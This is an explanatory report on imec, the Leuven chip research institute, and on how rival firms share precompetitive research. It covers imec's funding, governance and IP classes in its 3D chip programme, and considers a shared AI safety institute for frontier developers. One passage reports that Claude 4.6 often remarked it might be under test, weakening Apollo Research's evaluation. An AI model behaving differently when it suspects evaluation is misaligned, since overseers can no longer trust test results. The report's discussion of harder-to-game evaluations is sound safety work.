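# Imec and neutral research institutes shared by competing firms

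## Why rival firms share research, and two ways of organising it

Imec is a research institute for chip technology in Leuven, Belgium, which the government of Flanders set up in 1984. Competing firms, including Intel, Samsung and TSMC, pay imec for research they all need, and many post their own engineers to its laboratories. Rivals in several industries share research through similar bodies, which differ mainly in who runs them. Some answer to the firms that pay for them, while imec's customers do not govern it.

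Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

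### Why rivals pool research

A chipmaker runs a factory that turns discs of silicon, called wafers, into chips. Toolmakers build the machines it uses to print, etch and coat the wafers, and materials suppliers sell it the chemicals. In the late 1990s an average factory used about forty types of machine, and a wafer went through more than a hundred steps. Some chip companies, such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, only design chips and pay a chipmaker to produce them.

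At that time the industry was preparing to move from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers. A larger wafer carries more chips, but the change required new machines and a new factory design. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, put the likely cost of developing the machines above $10 billion, compared with roughly $1 billion for the previous size. Intel had led the earlier change to 150 mm, and IBM the change to 200 mm. Each bought or made the test wafers, subsidised the toolmakers and promised to buy the finished machines. Representatives of both firms reported that this had cost more than early access to the machines was worth, and Intel took two years longer than it expected to bring its first 150 mm factory to full volume. No firm could keep enough of the benefit to itself to justify leading again. By 1996 twenty-three chipmakers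 had joined one of two consortia, the International 300mm Initiative in Texas or Selete in Japan, to manage the change together.

Firms also shared research so that their suppliers would be ready at the same time. A production line can't run with one machine missing, and in 1998 Texas Instruments had a finished 300 mm factory standing empty because toolmakers had not yet delivered a complete set of machines. Luc Van den hove, then imec's chief executive, said in CSIS's *Understanding imec* (2024) that a new machine for printing circuits is of little use until a materials supplier has the right photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, ready for volume production. Joint planning lets suppliers work to one date and one set of specifications. Toolmakers had built ten different wafer carriers for the 200 mm generation, but the two consortia agreed to accept only two for the next.

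A shared timetable can also be wrong for every firm at once. The industry entered a downturn in 1997, and 200 mm factories stayed productive longer than planners had assumed. Toolmakers that had kept to the schedule, spending $25 million or more on each machine, ended up worse off than those that had ignored it. Ham and colleagues concluded that industry-wide planning may lead firms to bet on the same technologies and so increase the risk it is meant to spread.

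The case for sharing AI safety research starts from a different problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could push AI companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would prefer. Careful development takes time and money, and much of the harm from a careless product falls on people who never bought it. They modelled this as a game between two companies, each of which can develop carefully or carelessly. Let *a* be a company's expected payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless and *d* if both are careless. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other being careful. Care is the rational choice only if

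*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose the payoffs are *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, which are invented numbers. Each company does better by being careless whatever the other does, so both are careless and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. If sharing the work of building safety tests cut each company's cost of careful development by 2, *a* would rise to 5 and *b* to 2, and each would do better by being careful whatever the other did. Whether real savings would be large enough to make care the better choice is an open question. Askell and colleagues also assumed that being first to market brings at least a moderate advantage, and they presented their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

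### What counts as precompetitive

Precompetitive research produces results that several rivals need but none sells directly to customers. One example is imec's programme on low-k materials, which insulate parts of a chip from one another. *IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems* (Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues, 2013) reports that every participating firm received the general findings on how these materials work. A chipmaker cannot sell such findings, but it needs them to design its next manufacturing process. Imec places precompetitive work three to eight years ahead of the market. It mostly leaves research further from the market to universities, and at two to three years it works with one firm at a time.

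An example in AI safety is how to test a model that can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not treat its results for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 as reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) cites this case and calls for evaluations that are harder to recognise and to game. Every frontier developer needs such evaluations. The paper compares safety work of this type to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for the same orders. Imec's timescale does not suit AI, though. Casper and colleagues think better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months, so the boundary between shared and private research in AI has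 to depend on how a result will be used rather than on how far it is from the market.

Similarly, hospitals that wanted to disinfect rooms with ultraviolet lamps could not easily compare devices, because the industry lacked standard tests and data on the doses needed to kill particular germs. In *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, Poster, Postek and colleagues (2022) classed such needs as "infrastructural, not competitive" and proposed that manufacturers meet them jointly.

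Firms' views of what they can safely share also change with experience. *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* reports that most makers of silicon chips assumed before the mid-1980s that over half of what they knew was proprietary, but from the late 1980s most found that they could share over half of it.

The low-k programme also shows why some firms can share a result that others want kept secret. Several toolmakers took part, each with equipment that deposited a different material. A chipmaker wants to know which material performs best, since it will buy one of them, and it loses nothing if other chipmakers know too. But the toolmakers compete on these materials, so Imec gave the results on each material to the company that owned it and withheld them from rival equipment companies. The 300 mm consortia addressed the same concern differently. The Texas group tested most machines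 at the toolmakers' own sites, and Selete put up temporary barriers between similar machines in its laboratory. Chipmakers have secrets to protect too, since they guard their manufacturing recipes from one another.

So a result is precompetitive only for a particular group of firms. A shared set of safety tests may be precompetitive for frontier developers but threaten companies that sell AI testing. A record of how one developer's safeguards failed would help the others but embarrass that developer. Askell and colleagues pointed to a more basic obstacle. Ideas, data and code from AI research can be hard to separate from a company's product plans and in-house technical systems. Safety research can also make models more capable, expose sensitive information or give someone the means to do harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares four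 research areas by these risks. It focuses on rival states, but the first two risks also apply to rival companies.

### Members' consortium and neutral institute

A members' consortium is a research body whose members, the firms that pay for it, govern it and set its agenda jointly. A neutral institute sells no competing product and contracts separately with each firm it serves. These firms are called partners, and they have no share in governing the institute.

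The members of a consortium have to agree on its research agenda. Early plans for the International 300mm Initiative, an offshoot of the American chip consortium Sematech, included a budget of up to $100 million a year, but the prospective members settled on an eighteen-month project costing $26 million, about $2 million each. Imec drafts a programme itself, after talking to universities and companies, and then looks for partners. Leten and colleagues contrast the speed of this approach with Sematech's "time-consuming consensus model". Two of the five authors worked for imec, including the inventor of its standard programme, and the study is based on imec's documents and interviews with its managers. The comparison is therefore imec's view of a competitor.

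The two approaches also differ in who employs the researchers. Engineers on assignment from member firms filled about 90 percent of the technical posts at the 300mm Initiative, an arrangement inherited from Sematech and intended to bring knowledge back to the members. In imec's programme on stacking chips, 69 percent of the team were imec employees, 24 percent were partners' employees working at the institute, known as residents, and 7 percent were doctoral students. An institute that employs most of its own researchers keeps most of its expertise when a partner leaves.

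A consortium tends to treat its members alike on ownership. Sematech licensed all its research results to its members, on conditions tied to their fees. At imec, ownership depends on who made the invention, and each partner's contract specifies which results that partner may use. Imec keeps rights to most of what a programme produces and uses this knowledge to start the next one.

A firm that joins as a member pays dues towards an agenda it has helped to choose, and usually sends staff. A partner signs its own contract to join what imec calls an affiliation programme, which is joint research on a single technology. The contract defines the scope and the rights to results, and the partner pays an entrance fee and then a yearly fee.

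In practice, the two models overlap. Van den hove himself described imec's precompetitive programmes as "consortium-like", and partners' senior managers meet imec twice a year to discuss whether a programme should continue. Companies provide more than three quarters of imec's budget, which gives them influence even without a vote. Imec is therefore neutral between rival firms, but not necessarily independent of the industry as a whole.

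### What AI developers could share

Shared AI safety research infrastructure means the tests, tools, computing power, access to models, incident data and specialist staff that several frontier developers could use for safety research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, drew up a table of what such companies could do together, and other authors have filled in parts of it. Taken together, their proposals would include:

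- Tests for dangerous capabilities and for unwanted behaviour, with the datasets behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot exercise in 2025 in which each tested the other's models.
- Models that developers build jointly for trying out tests, so that nobody has to expose a commercial product.
- Safety methods and tools, such as filters that keep material on weapons out of the data on which models train.
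- Secure access to commercial models for outside evaluators. Ideally this would be double-blind: the evaluator could not read the model's parameters, and the developer would not know exactly which tests the evaluator ran.
- Computing power for safety work, which would matter most to smaller developers.
- Records of incidents and near misses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes anonymised sharing and curated datasets, and suggests exploring tiered access and membership fees.
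- Specialists to run the tests, maintain the tools and look after the data.

Felstead's table also includes technical standards and an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. Those are rules for how the companies behave, and a body that did research well might be badly suited to enforcing them.

Competition law is a concern for firms that share research. The United States relaxed its antitrust law for research consortia in 1984, and firms had registered over 575 of them by the end of 1995. Felstead nevertheless finds real concern among frontier developers that working together will attract regulators' attention, and argues that this possibility alone can deter them, even where the legal worry is unfounded.

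### The question and the criteria

This infrastructure could be housed in a neutral institute or a members' consortium, and this section considers which is better and under what conditions. The longest experience comes from four organisations outside AI: imec; Sematech; Natcast, an American attempt to build a centre comparable to imec; and the Health Effects Institute, whose findings can hurt the companies that fund it. We compare them on six criteria.

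The two ways of organising shared research differ first in how they start. Someone has to spend money before there is anything to join. Imec takes that risk alone each time it drafts a programme, whereas a consortium needs firms that already agree. Broad participation also matters, because a common test is a poor basis for comparing developers if half of them stay away. Firms can also leave, as Samsung and LG Semicon left the 300mm Initiative at the end of 1997. How well secrets are protected determines how much participants will share.

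Independence from funders may matter more for AI safety than it did for chips. A chipmaker that pays for research on insulating materials generally wants to know if one fails, because it can then choose another. An AI developer, by contrast, may have to delay a product if its model fails a safety test. Speed also matters because models change within months, and a slow research body may deliver a good test for a model no longer in use.

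The last criterion is durability. MCC, an American computing research consortium founded in 1982, struggled from the beginning to balance long-term research against its members' desire for quicker commercial returns, as the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) describes.

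## Imec's founding, funding and governance

### A regional plan that outgrew its region

Flanders is the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, with about 6.8 million people and its own government. State reforms gave it control of its economic policy while Belgium's mining, steel and textile industries were in steep decline. In 1982 the Flemish government under Gaston Geens launched the Third Industrial Revolution in Flanders, a programme to build new industries around microelectronics, biotechnology and advanced materials. De Decker and Loiseau explain in a policy brief for the Egmont Institute (2025) that the plan combined research with manufacturing. In 1984 Flanders gained imec in Leuven to do the research and MIETEC, a factory in Oudenaarde, to make chips.

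Imec's founder, Roger Van Overstraeten, earned his doctorate at Stanford and then returned to the university in Leuven. He wanted an unrivalled laboratory for chip research and persisted although many people doubted it could work. Officials knew that Flemish research was often excellent but seldom used in manufacturing. According to *Imec* (Shivakumar, 2024), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, the government initially invested about $72 million, and Imec started with about 70 staff.

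Policymakers intended imec to work only with the region's universities and companies. But Flanders had too few microelectronics firms to keep such an institute busy, so imec's managers offered its research to companies everywhere. Flanders had also planned to develop a chip industry alongside imec. Forty years later, imec was a world-leading institute, but the region had no large chipmaker. After a series of mergers and takeovers, the factory ended up as BelGaN, which went bankrupt in 2024.

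### From grants to contracts

Imec's revenue in 1984 was €6.5 million, and more than 90 percent of it came from public grants, according to Leten and colleagues. The government wanted imec to earn half its income from other sources eventually. Imec started its first affiliation programmes between 1992 and 1994 and reached the target in the mid-1990s. Until then, Flanders provided most of the funding, and imec had not yet shown that rival firms would share research there.

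By 2011 revenue had grown to €300 million, with 15 percent from public grants. *Evaluatie van IMEC* (Van der Beken and Van Hoed, 2016), an evaluation for the Flemish government, put the public share that year at 16.0 percent and found that it fell to 12.1 percent in 2015. The share fell mainly because companies were buying more research. Income from contracts with international industry rose by €52 million, or 23.5 percent, in the last two years of that period.

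The public share of imec's funding then rose again. In 2017 Flanders raised imec's annual grant to €108 million under a new five-year agreement, according to IEN Europe's *Imec's Longer-term Strategic Research Financed by Flemish Government* (2017). The previous agreement had started from a base of about €48 million, but the two amounts aren't directly comparable because imec merged in 2016 with iMinds, a digital research centre with about 1,000 researchers that Flanders also supported. Part of the increase probably replaced iMinds' earlier funding. The Flemish budget for 2022 included extra funds for another new agreement, according to Departement EWI's *Speurgids 2022 Ondernemen & Innoveren*.

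Revenue reached €680 million in 2020 (imec, 2021) and €941 million in 2023. Of the 2023 total, 75 percent came from industry, 16 percent from Flanders, 6 percent from the European Union and 3 percent from other public programmes. The public share was therefore 25 percent, up from roughly 17 percent in 2015. The 12.1 percent figure for 2015 is not comparable because it leaves out European and other project funding, worth about 5 percent of income at the time. Companies' contribution grew from about €270 million a year in the mid-2010s to about €700 million in 2023, but public funding grew faster.

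The latest figures are for 2025. Imec had operating income of €1,217 million, of which €846 million, about 70 percent, came from research contracts and similar work, according to *잘 키운 연구소 imec, 1조 매출 내고 거대 생태계 만들었다*, an article in the Korean newspaper *Busan Ilbo* (김, 2026). That percentage may not have been calculated in the same way as the industry share for 2023, so it is weak evidence of a further decline. Imec is a non-profit organisation but ended the year with a surplus of €146 million. About 7,000 people worked there, including 850 to 900 employed by other companies or universities.

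### What the grant pays for

In 2024 an interviewer from CSIS asked Van den hove why imec still needed subsidies after forty years, while American planners talked about research centres that would support themselves after five. He answered that public money lets imec start work too early for industry to finance. Imec tries to set the direction of chip technology for the next ten to twenty years, and few companies will pay for research that far ahead.

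One programme's finances fit this account. Imec ran its own experiments for about three years before opening its chip-stacking programme to partners in 2008. Once the partners joined, public funding made up only 2 percent of the programme's turnover. The early risk therefore fell largely on imec and its public funder.

The grant also protects imec's research agenda from its partners' demands for short-term results. Van der Beken and Van Hoed found that partners were pressing imec for more applied work, and they listed pressure on basic research as a threat to its long-term capacity to innovate. MCC, the American computing consortium, faced the same pressure from its members. An institute funded entirely by contracts would probably shift towards its customers' immediate needs.

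Van den hove had an obvious interest in defending the subsidy, and imec's surplus in 2025 was about as large as the Flemish contribution in 2023, which gives some reason to doubt that it needs the money. However, one good year does not prove that imec could do without the grant, because it has to keep replacing its equipment, and the most advanced machines for printing circuits cost around half a billion dollars each.

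### Paying for cleanrooms

Chip research needs cleanrooms, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. Flanders has helped pay for imec's cleanrooms separately from the annual grant. In 2009 it contributed €35 million towards a €75 million extension of 2,800 square metres. In 2012 it planned to support a cleanroom for 450 mm wafers, which many people expected to follow 300 mm wafers. The industry never agreed to the change, and imec enlarged its 300 mm facilities instead.

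That extension opened in 2016 with 4,000 square metres. Shivakumar puts its total cost, including equipment, at more than €1 billion, with a tenth from Flanders and over €900 million from joint research with more than 90 industrial partners. According to the 2016 evaluation, however, Flanders invested its €100 million first, on condition that the cleanroom would bring in another €900 million from industrial partners over the ten years to 2026.

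Imec expected to do much better than the condition required. Its business plan forecast €676 million in additional research spending by partners and €1.5 billion in equipment by 2026. Most of the equipment was to come from toolmakers, which install their newest machines at imec because they need an advanced production line to test them alongside the latest processes. Imec gets up-to-date equipment without having to buy all of it, and a large part of the industry's contribution is therefore in machines rather than cash.

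In May 2024 imec secured €2.5 billion for its next expansion, a pilot line called NanoIC. A pilot line is a small but complete production line for research, and this one is for chips beyond the "2 nm" generation, the most advanced that manufacturers were then preparing to produce. The European Union and Flanders promised €1.4 billion and industry €1.1 billion, so governments are paying 56 percent of the cost, compared with a tenth for the 2016 expansion. The European Union wants the investment to reduce its dependence on chips from East Asia, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, has called imec essential to Europe's economic security.

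In its overview of 2025, imec reported that it had signed the grant agreement with the Chips Joint Undertaking, the European body that funds this research, and had issued the first tenders for equipment. The first machines were arriving, and under a March 2025 agreement the Dutch toolmaker ASML was to install its full product range. Imec has since opened the pilot line. The trade site Optics.org reported in *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC* that construction of the line's new 4,000-square-metre cleanroom had not begun at the opening. More than a hundred new machines are due over five years, some at partner institutes in France, Germany, Finland, Romania and Ireland.

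### Who governs imec

Imec consists of a non-profit association under Belgian law, a foundation called imec International, and their subsidiaries. The association's board appoints the foundation's directors, an arrangement designed to keep decisions in Flanders. No imec executive sits on either board, and nine of the foundation's fourteen directors were independent at the end of 2025, according to imec's *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026). A separate executive board of managers runs the institute.

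Whether customers sit on imec's board matters to rival companies. Van der Beken and Van Hoed found no representatives of customer firms on the board in 2016, and concluded that this secured imec's independence from industry. Shivakumar describes a board with four professors from Flemish universities, two people from Flemish industry, two nominees of the economics ministry and one of the education ministry. Neither of imec's boards had nine members in 2025, so this description may be out of date. On the board he describes, the two directors from Flemish industry would not be independent of imec's customers if their own companies bought research from it, as some Flemish companies do. In 2015 imec earned €127 million from firms with a factory or laboratory in Flanders, including foreign firms.

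The Flemish government sets conditions through five-year agreements. Under the agreement for 2012 to 2016 it paid 90 percent of the annual grant in instalments and held back the rest until imec had shown that it had spent the money properly and met its targets. There were seven targets:

- scientific publications
- patent applications
- doctoral students
- alliances with other research institutions
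- additional companies reached in Flanders
- new spin-off companies
- hours of training

Imec received the final 10 percent of its grant in full if it met at least six of its seven targets. If it met five, it received 70 percent of that amount; if it met four, 40 percent; and if it met fewer, nothing. Imec met all seven every year from 2012 to 2015. The possible penalty was small because grants were about 12 percent of imec's income, so a tenth of the grant was little more than 1 percent of income. The evaluation before each renewal probably matters more. In 2016 it included about twenty interviews, a comparison with foreign institutes and a visit by an international panel.

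The evaluators also heard repeated criticism of the targets. Imec's target for each year was based on an average of previous years, so one exceptional year raised the targets for the next three. People also doubted whether spin-offs and training hours were a good measure of what the region gained. None of the seven targets measured whether imec treated its partners fairly or kept their secrets. The government left that to imec and to the partners, who could take their money elsewhere.

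Within these limits, imec chooses its own research. It draws up a five-year business plan, which the Flemish government and panels of outside experts review. Twice a year, professors and researchers from core partners (firms that join a broad set of programmes) examine each project and suggest changes. They cannot impose these changes, but imec can hardly ignore a company that pays for several programmes and may decide not to renew.

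Van den hove handed over as chief executive to Patrick Vandenameele in April 2026 and became chairman of the board. He had led imec since 2009, after Van Overstraeten and Gilbert Declerck. Imec had three chief executives in 42 years, all of them professors at the university in Leuven, which gave partners unusual continuity for the long projects they entrust to it. A drawback of the new arrangement is that Van den hove now chairs the board that supervises a strategy he largely devised.

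### Does neutrality depend on having no home champion?

Van den hove told CSIS that the absence of a big Belgian chip company was "probably the most important reason for our success". He argued that imec, without such a company to dominate its strategy, could become a "Switzerland of semiconductors" that American, European, Taiwanese, Korean and Japanese firms accept as neutral. Most other large centres for chip research are in places with major chipmakers, which the centres tend to support for political and economic reasons.

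This advantage was partly accidental. The Flemish government founded both imec and the chip factory MIETEC, and if MIETEC had grown into a major chipmaker, Flemish politicians might well have expected imec to help it first.

Imec's best-known act of neutrality was its refusal in 2008 to join research projects under Eureka, an intergovernmental scheme for industrial research in Europe. It objected that such programmes were often "a form of support for national champions". An institute whose country had such a champion would have found it much harder to refuse, since that firm would probably have wanted the money. The episode therefore partly supports Van den hove's explanation, but the stated reason is imec's own, and imec later took a limited part in Eureka projects. The refusal also suggests that imec's neutrality depended on its managers' decisions as well as on geography.

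Van der Beken and Van Hoed compared imec with CEA-Leti in France, Fraunhofer IPMS in Germany and Tyndall in Ireland. Contracts with industry provided 77 percent of imec's income, a far higher share than at the others, and imec worked with far more companies. France and Germany are home to large chipmakers, STMicroelectronics and Infineon, so their institutes fit the theory that imec benefited from having no such company at home. Ireland has no large chipmaker of its own, only foreign-owned factories, yet Tyndall had not attracted industry on imec's scale either. All three institutes regarded imec's cleanroom as unique. The lack of a large domestic chipmaker probably made imec's promise of neutrality believable, but companies also needed a reason to come, which decades of Flemish funding had provided.

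Large customers can also threaten neutrality. The evaluators counted long-term dependence on particular core partners among imec's weaknesses. They warned that mergers in the chip industry would leave imec with fewer customers and make it more dependent on each. They also advised imec to ensure that its projects kept enough in common between partners and did not become ordinary contracts in which one company owned all the results. De Decker and Loiseau argue that companies from outside the European Union already influence imec's research priorities. Dependence on large customers would be a worse problem for an AI safety institute that relied on fees, since only a handful of frontier developers could pay them.

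Being neutral between companies also does not make imec neutral between states, as its withdrawal from work with Chinese firms shows.

### What Flanders gets for its money

Flemish taxpayers help fund Imec, though most of its customers are foreign. Critics of similar schemes elsewhere have argued that this arrangement does little for the local economy. Shivakumar disagrees, arguing that Imec gives work to local subcontractors and trains hundreds of doctoral students, and that engineers who have spent time in Leuven may later recommend Flanders when their companies choose a site.

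Shivakumar reports that a 2020 analysis estimated that each euro from the Flemish government produced €7 of value added in the Belgian economy and €3.70 in tax revenue. Value added is the value of an organisation's output minus the cost of the goods and services it buys in. The analysis also estimated that each million euros of this funding created 23 jobs at imec and 67 elsewhere in Belgium.

Van Gerven's *Imec returns 8 euros for every euro invested*, published in the trade magazine *Bits&Chips* in January 2020, reports a slightly higher return of €8 per public euro. It also gives totals for 2009 to 2018 of €4.9 billion in value added and €2.6 billion in taxes. Dividing these totals by the ratios of 7 and 3.7, respectively, implies in both cases that Flanders spent about €700 million over the decade. Dividing the value added by 8 implies only about €610 million. The two estimates may therefore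 differ in what they count as public money.

The Flemish Department of Economy, Science and Innovation published the study. Shivakumar calls the analysis independent, but the department is not a fully disinterested publisher, because it commissioned the 2016 evaluation and, under the agreement then in force, decided whether imec had earned the last tenth of its grant.

Shivakumar does not describe the method, but a similar study, IDEA Consult's *Impact of European RTOs* (2018), shows how such estimates generally work. It covered imec and eight other institutes for their European association. IDEA Consult started with the jobs at the institutes, estimated how many more their activity supported elsewhere in the economy, and also looked at spin-off companies and tax revenue. It found four jobs elsewhere for each job at an institute. The 2020 figures for imec are lower, at about three, but even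 at that ratio roughly three quarters of the jobs credited to imec are outside it.

The €7 figure also depends heavily on dividing the benefits by public money alone. In 2015, imec received more than seven euros from other sources for every euro of government funding, so much of the return may reflect partners' money passing through Leuven. Flanders gains from that money if the partners would otherwise have spent it abroad, but this is not evidence that the research itself multiplied the grant sevenfold. A new institute with few paying partners could not expect a similar figure.

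A full assessment would also have to consider how imec's engineers and government funding would otherwise have been used. De Decker and Loiseau worry that imec takes so much of Belgium's limited supply of chip specialists that other ventures have too few. They add that none of imec's spin-offs has reached a value of $1 billion or grown to 500 employees. But an estimate confined to Belgium leaves out any gains to chipmakers and their customers in the rest of the world, where most of imec's partners are.

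## How imec divides results among rivals: the 3D chip programme

Johan Van Helleputte, then in charge of business development at imec, devised the affiliation programme in the early 1990s. By 2013 imec was running twelve programmes, and 587 companies had taken part in at least one. Leten and colleagues describe in detail the programme on three-dimensional (3D) chips, which opened in 2008.

Van Helleputte was one of the study's two authors from imec. The other, André Clerix, directed imec's patent portfolio and litigation. Both knew the contracts firsthand, so the study is a good source for their terms, but a weaker one for how well those terms suited the partners, because the researchers interviewed only imec's managers.

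### From experiments to contracts

An ordinary chip has its transistors in a single layer. In 3D integration, engineers stack thinned chips and connect them through tiny copper-filled holes in the silicon, called through-silicon vias. They hoped stacked chips would use less power and allow new designs.

Imec's researchers noticed the opportunity in discussions with universities and companies, and began experiments in 2005. They also surveyed other laboratories' work to pick the most promising methods. After three years imec had a research plan and a stock of background IP, the knowledge and patents that a programme needs from the start. This IP gave companies a reason to join, because imec seldom licenses important background technology to companies outside its programmes.

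Imec drafted the programme and then negotiated a separate contract with each company, specifying what imec had to deliver. Work with partners began once the first key companies had signed, and others joined later. In July 2008, Qualcomm became the first company without a chip factory to sign up, as Semiconductor Digest (2008) reported.

Three months later, after Qualcomm had already committed itself, imec's engineers made the first stack that showed their method worked. They thinned one chip to 25 micrometres, about a third as thick as a human hair, and bonded it to another through vias 5 micrometres wide. Test circuits spread across both layers worked with no loss of signal quality. The programme's director, Eric Beyne, said in Semiconductor Digest's *IMEC Research Energetically Stacks Up* that imec could now accept test circuits from its partners, although it was still difficult to get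 the surfaces flat and free of particles.

The partners at the end of 2008 included Samsung, Micron and Qimonda, which competed in memory chips, and Intel, Texas Instruments and Infineon, which made other kinds. The toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research had also joined, as had Amkor, which packages chips for other companies. About five years after it started, the programme had 34 partners, including vendors of chip-design software.

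Some suppliers brought one product to test. Dow Corning brought a material for bonding wafers temporarily during 3D processing, according to eeNews Europe's *imec's programmes for 3D IC semiconductor packaging boosted*. The company wanted to refine the material on imec's equipment, and imec could use it in its own research.

Suppliers provided 14 percent of the programme's turnover, and public funds 2 percent. The remaining 84 percent came from other partners, such as chipmakers and chip designers. These companies would eventually make or sell 3D chips, and their contracts gave them the widest access to results.

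By 2013 the programme had produced 13 patent filings and 74 scientific papers. Partners were using its results in their own research and in early production trials. Patent and paper counts are a poor measure of how much money those results saved or earned, and Leten and colleagues do not estimate either amount.

### What a partner pays for

A partner's entrance and yearly fees cover access to the background IP, use of imec's laboratories and researchers, and the work of setting up and running the programme.

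In return, the partner receives a licence to use foreground IP, the knowledge and patents that the programme produces, within the limits of its contract. The licence is non-exclusive, so imec can grant the same rights to other partners. It is also non-transferable, meaning the partner cannot pass it to a company outside the programme without the consent of imec and of the partners that contributed to the result. Otherwise a firm could get the results from a partner without joining the programme or paying for it.

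The licence's scope depends on the partner's business. In the 3D programme, companies that would use the technology in their own chips got design and manufacturing results, while a toolmaker got results about its own machines. A company that only designs chips has little use for most manufacturing results, but it needs to know how the next process will affect its designs.

An invented example shows what one chipmaker might gain. Suppose a programme costs €20 million a year for five years. The chipmaker pays €1 million to enter and €2 million a year, and it sends two engineers who each cost it €200,000 a year. Over five years it spends €11 million on fees and €2 million on staff. If its contract covers results that cost €70 million to produce, it gets access to about €5.40 of research for every euro it spends.

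That ratio overstates the benefit, because the company would probably not have done €70 million of research by itself. If it would otherwise have spent €25 million on the parts it needed most, joining saves it €12 million. Its competitors in the programme also receive the shared results, so it can gain an advantage over them only through what it adds privately or how quickly it applies the results.

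A company that has already chosen another technical route can still benefit from joining. It can follow an alternative through the programme while its own laboratory works on the chosen route, which is useful when nobody yet knows which will succeed.

### Four classes of results

Imec divides foreground IP into four classes, according to who made it and who may see it.

| Class | Who makes it | Who owns it | Who may use it |
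|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Imec's researchers alone | Imec | Imec, and partners whose contracts include a licence |
| R1 | Imec's researchers together with one or more partners | Normally imec and those partners jointly | The owners as they wish; other partners under licence, where their contracts allow |
| R1* | A partner, alone or with imec | Normally as for R1 | The owners, and any partners that the restrictions do not exclude |
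| R2 | Imec's researchers and one partner, in a private project | That partner alone | That partner alone |

Most of what a programme produces is R0 or R1, and imec shares it widely among the partners. Whether a result is R0 or R1 depends largely on residents, who are partner employees working at imec. When a resident contributes to an invention, their employer normally becomes a co-owner and can use or license it freely, while a company that contributed nothing has only the licence in its contract. This gives partners a reason to send capable engineers as well as money.

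R1* covers results that a partner does not want certain others to see. In the low-k programme, every partner received the general findings (R1), but imec withheld measurements of how one equipment company's material performed (R1*) from that company's rivals. Without this restriction, each supplier would have paid for research that could reveal its product's weaknesses to competitors.

The restriction may have disadvantaged chipmakers too. Leten and colleagues write that imec shared the measurements only with the company that owned the material. If that is literally true, chipmakers did not get the measurements either and had to ask the suppliers for them. Imec's own staff could compare all the materials, so the arrangement also depended on their discretion. Suppliers in the 3D programme negotiated similar restrictions on data about their machines and materials.

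R2 is private research that a partner buys alongside the shared programme. After the 3D programme developed its through-silicon vias, some partners wanted to apply them to their own wafers and manufacturing processes. They agreed the content and conditions with imec beforehand, paid the full cost and kept the results, which imec may not share or reuse. Most partners in the 3D programme had negotiated the right to a limited amount of this work.

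Two companies can take part in the same programme and leave with different collections of knowledge. Leten and colleagues call each collection an "IP fingerprint". It combines the background IP and shared results with whatever the company has kept private.

### Rivals in one laboratory

Residents made up about a quarter of the 3D team. In 2012, imec as a whole had 350 residents, 250 doctoral students and 1,300 employees of its own. Residents take home practical knowledge that a report or patent may leave out, and they tell imec what matters in a working factory.

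An imec employee manages each part of a programme, and project managers and a scientific director coordinate the parts. The research teams meet every week or two. Imec presents new results at twice-yearly meetings with partners' senior managers. The contracts determine who may attend these meetings, so the classes of IP affect attendance as well as the right to use patents.

A contract cannot stop engineers from rival companies talking informally. Imec has guidelines on competition law and a code of conduct for its partners, and it controls access to data and monitors its systems for leaks. In 2025 it also started a project to improve security inside its chip-production facilities. These measures show that imec takes the risk seriously, but not how often secrets have leaked.

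### Who owns joint results

Published accounts differ on who owns the results of joint work. Shivakumar writes that imec holds the foreground IP and licenses it to the participating partners. Leten and colleagues write that imec and the contributing partners co-own the results, usually through joint patents.

Separating the classes resolves most of the disagreement. Imec alone owns R0, while co-ownership is the standard rule for R1. But imec prefers to own joint inventions outright, which gives it more control and reduces paperwork, so it tries to negotiate sole ownership in exchange for a licence that the partner can sublicense. In other cases imec settles for a licence, provided that it can pass the rights on to partners in later programmes. Shivakumar's description therefore fits R0 and imec's preferred arrangement for R1, but it is too broad as a general rule.

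An earlier paper from inside imec, Ryckaert and Van den Broeck's *IMEC Industrial Affiliation Program (IIAP) as IPR model* (2008), also describes both arrangements, "licensing and/or co-ownership", with non-exclusive licences as the basis. They write that imec tries to limit the dilution of IP so that the technology remains easy to transfer. A patent with many owners can be hard to transfer, which helps to explain why imec prefers to be the sole owner.

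Shivakumar also reports that partners negotiate terms case by case, that an exclusive licence usually costs extra, and that imec may ask for royalties on later sales. An exclusive licence to a shared result would conflict with the other partners' non-exclusive rights, so exclusive licences presumably apply to results outside the shared part of a programme, or to uses that no other partner has paid for.

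One imec contract is public, though it governs a different scheme, imec.icon, in which Flemish public money subsidises companies and research groups to work on joint projects. Under imec's *Collaboration Agreement for Interdisciplinary Collaborative Research Project* (2019), each party owns what it makes. If several parties make something and their contributions can't be separated, they own it jointly. Each co-owner may use it and grant non-exclusive licences without asking or paying the others. The co-owners split patent costs equally, and one that stops paying gives up its share.

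These terms resemble R1, but the parties to an imec.icon project make decisions differently. They all sign one agreement, and a new partner can join only if every member of the steering committee consents. In the 3D programme, imec could add a company by signing one more contract. Separate contracts therefore let imec expand an affiliation programme quickly, whereas a joint agreement requires slower collective decisions.

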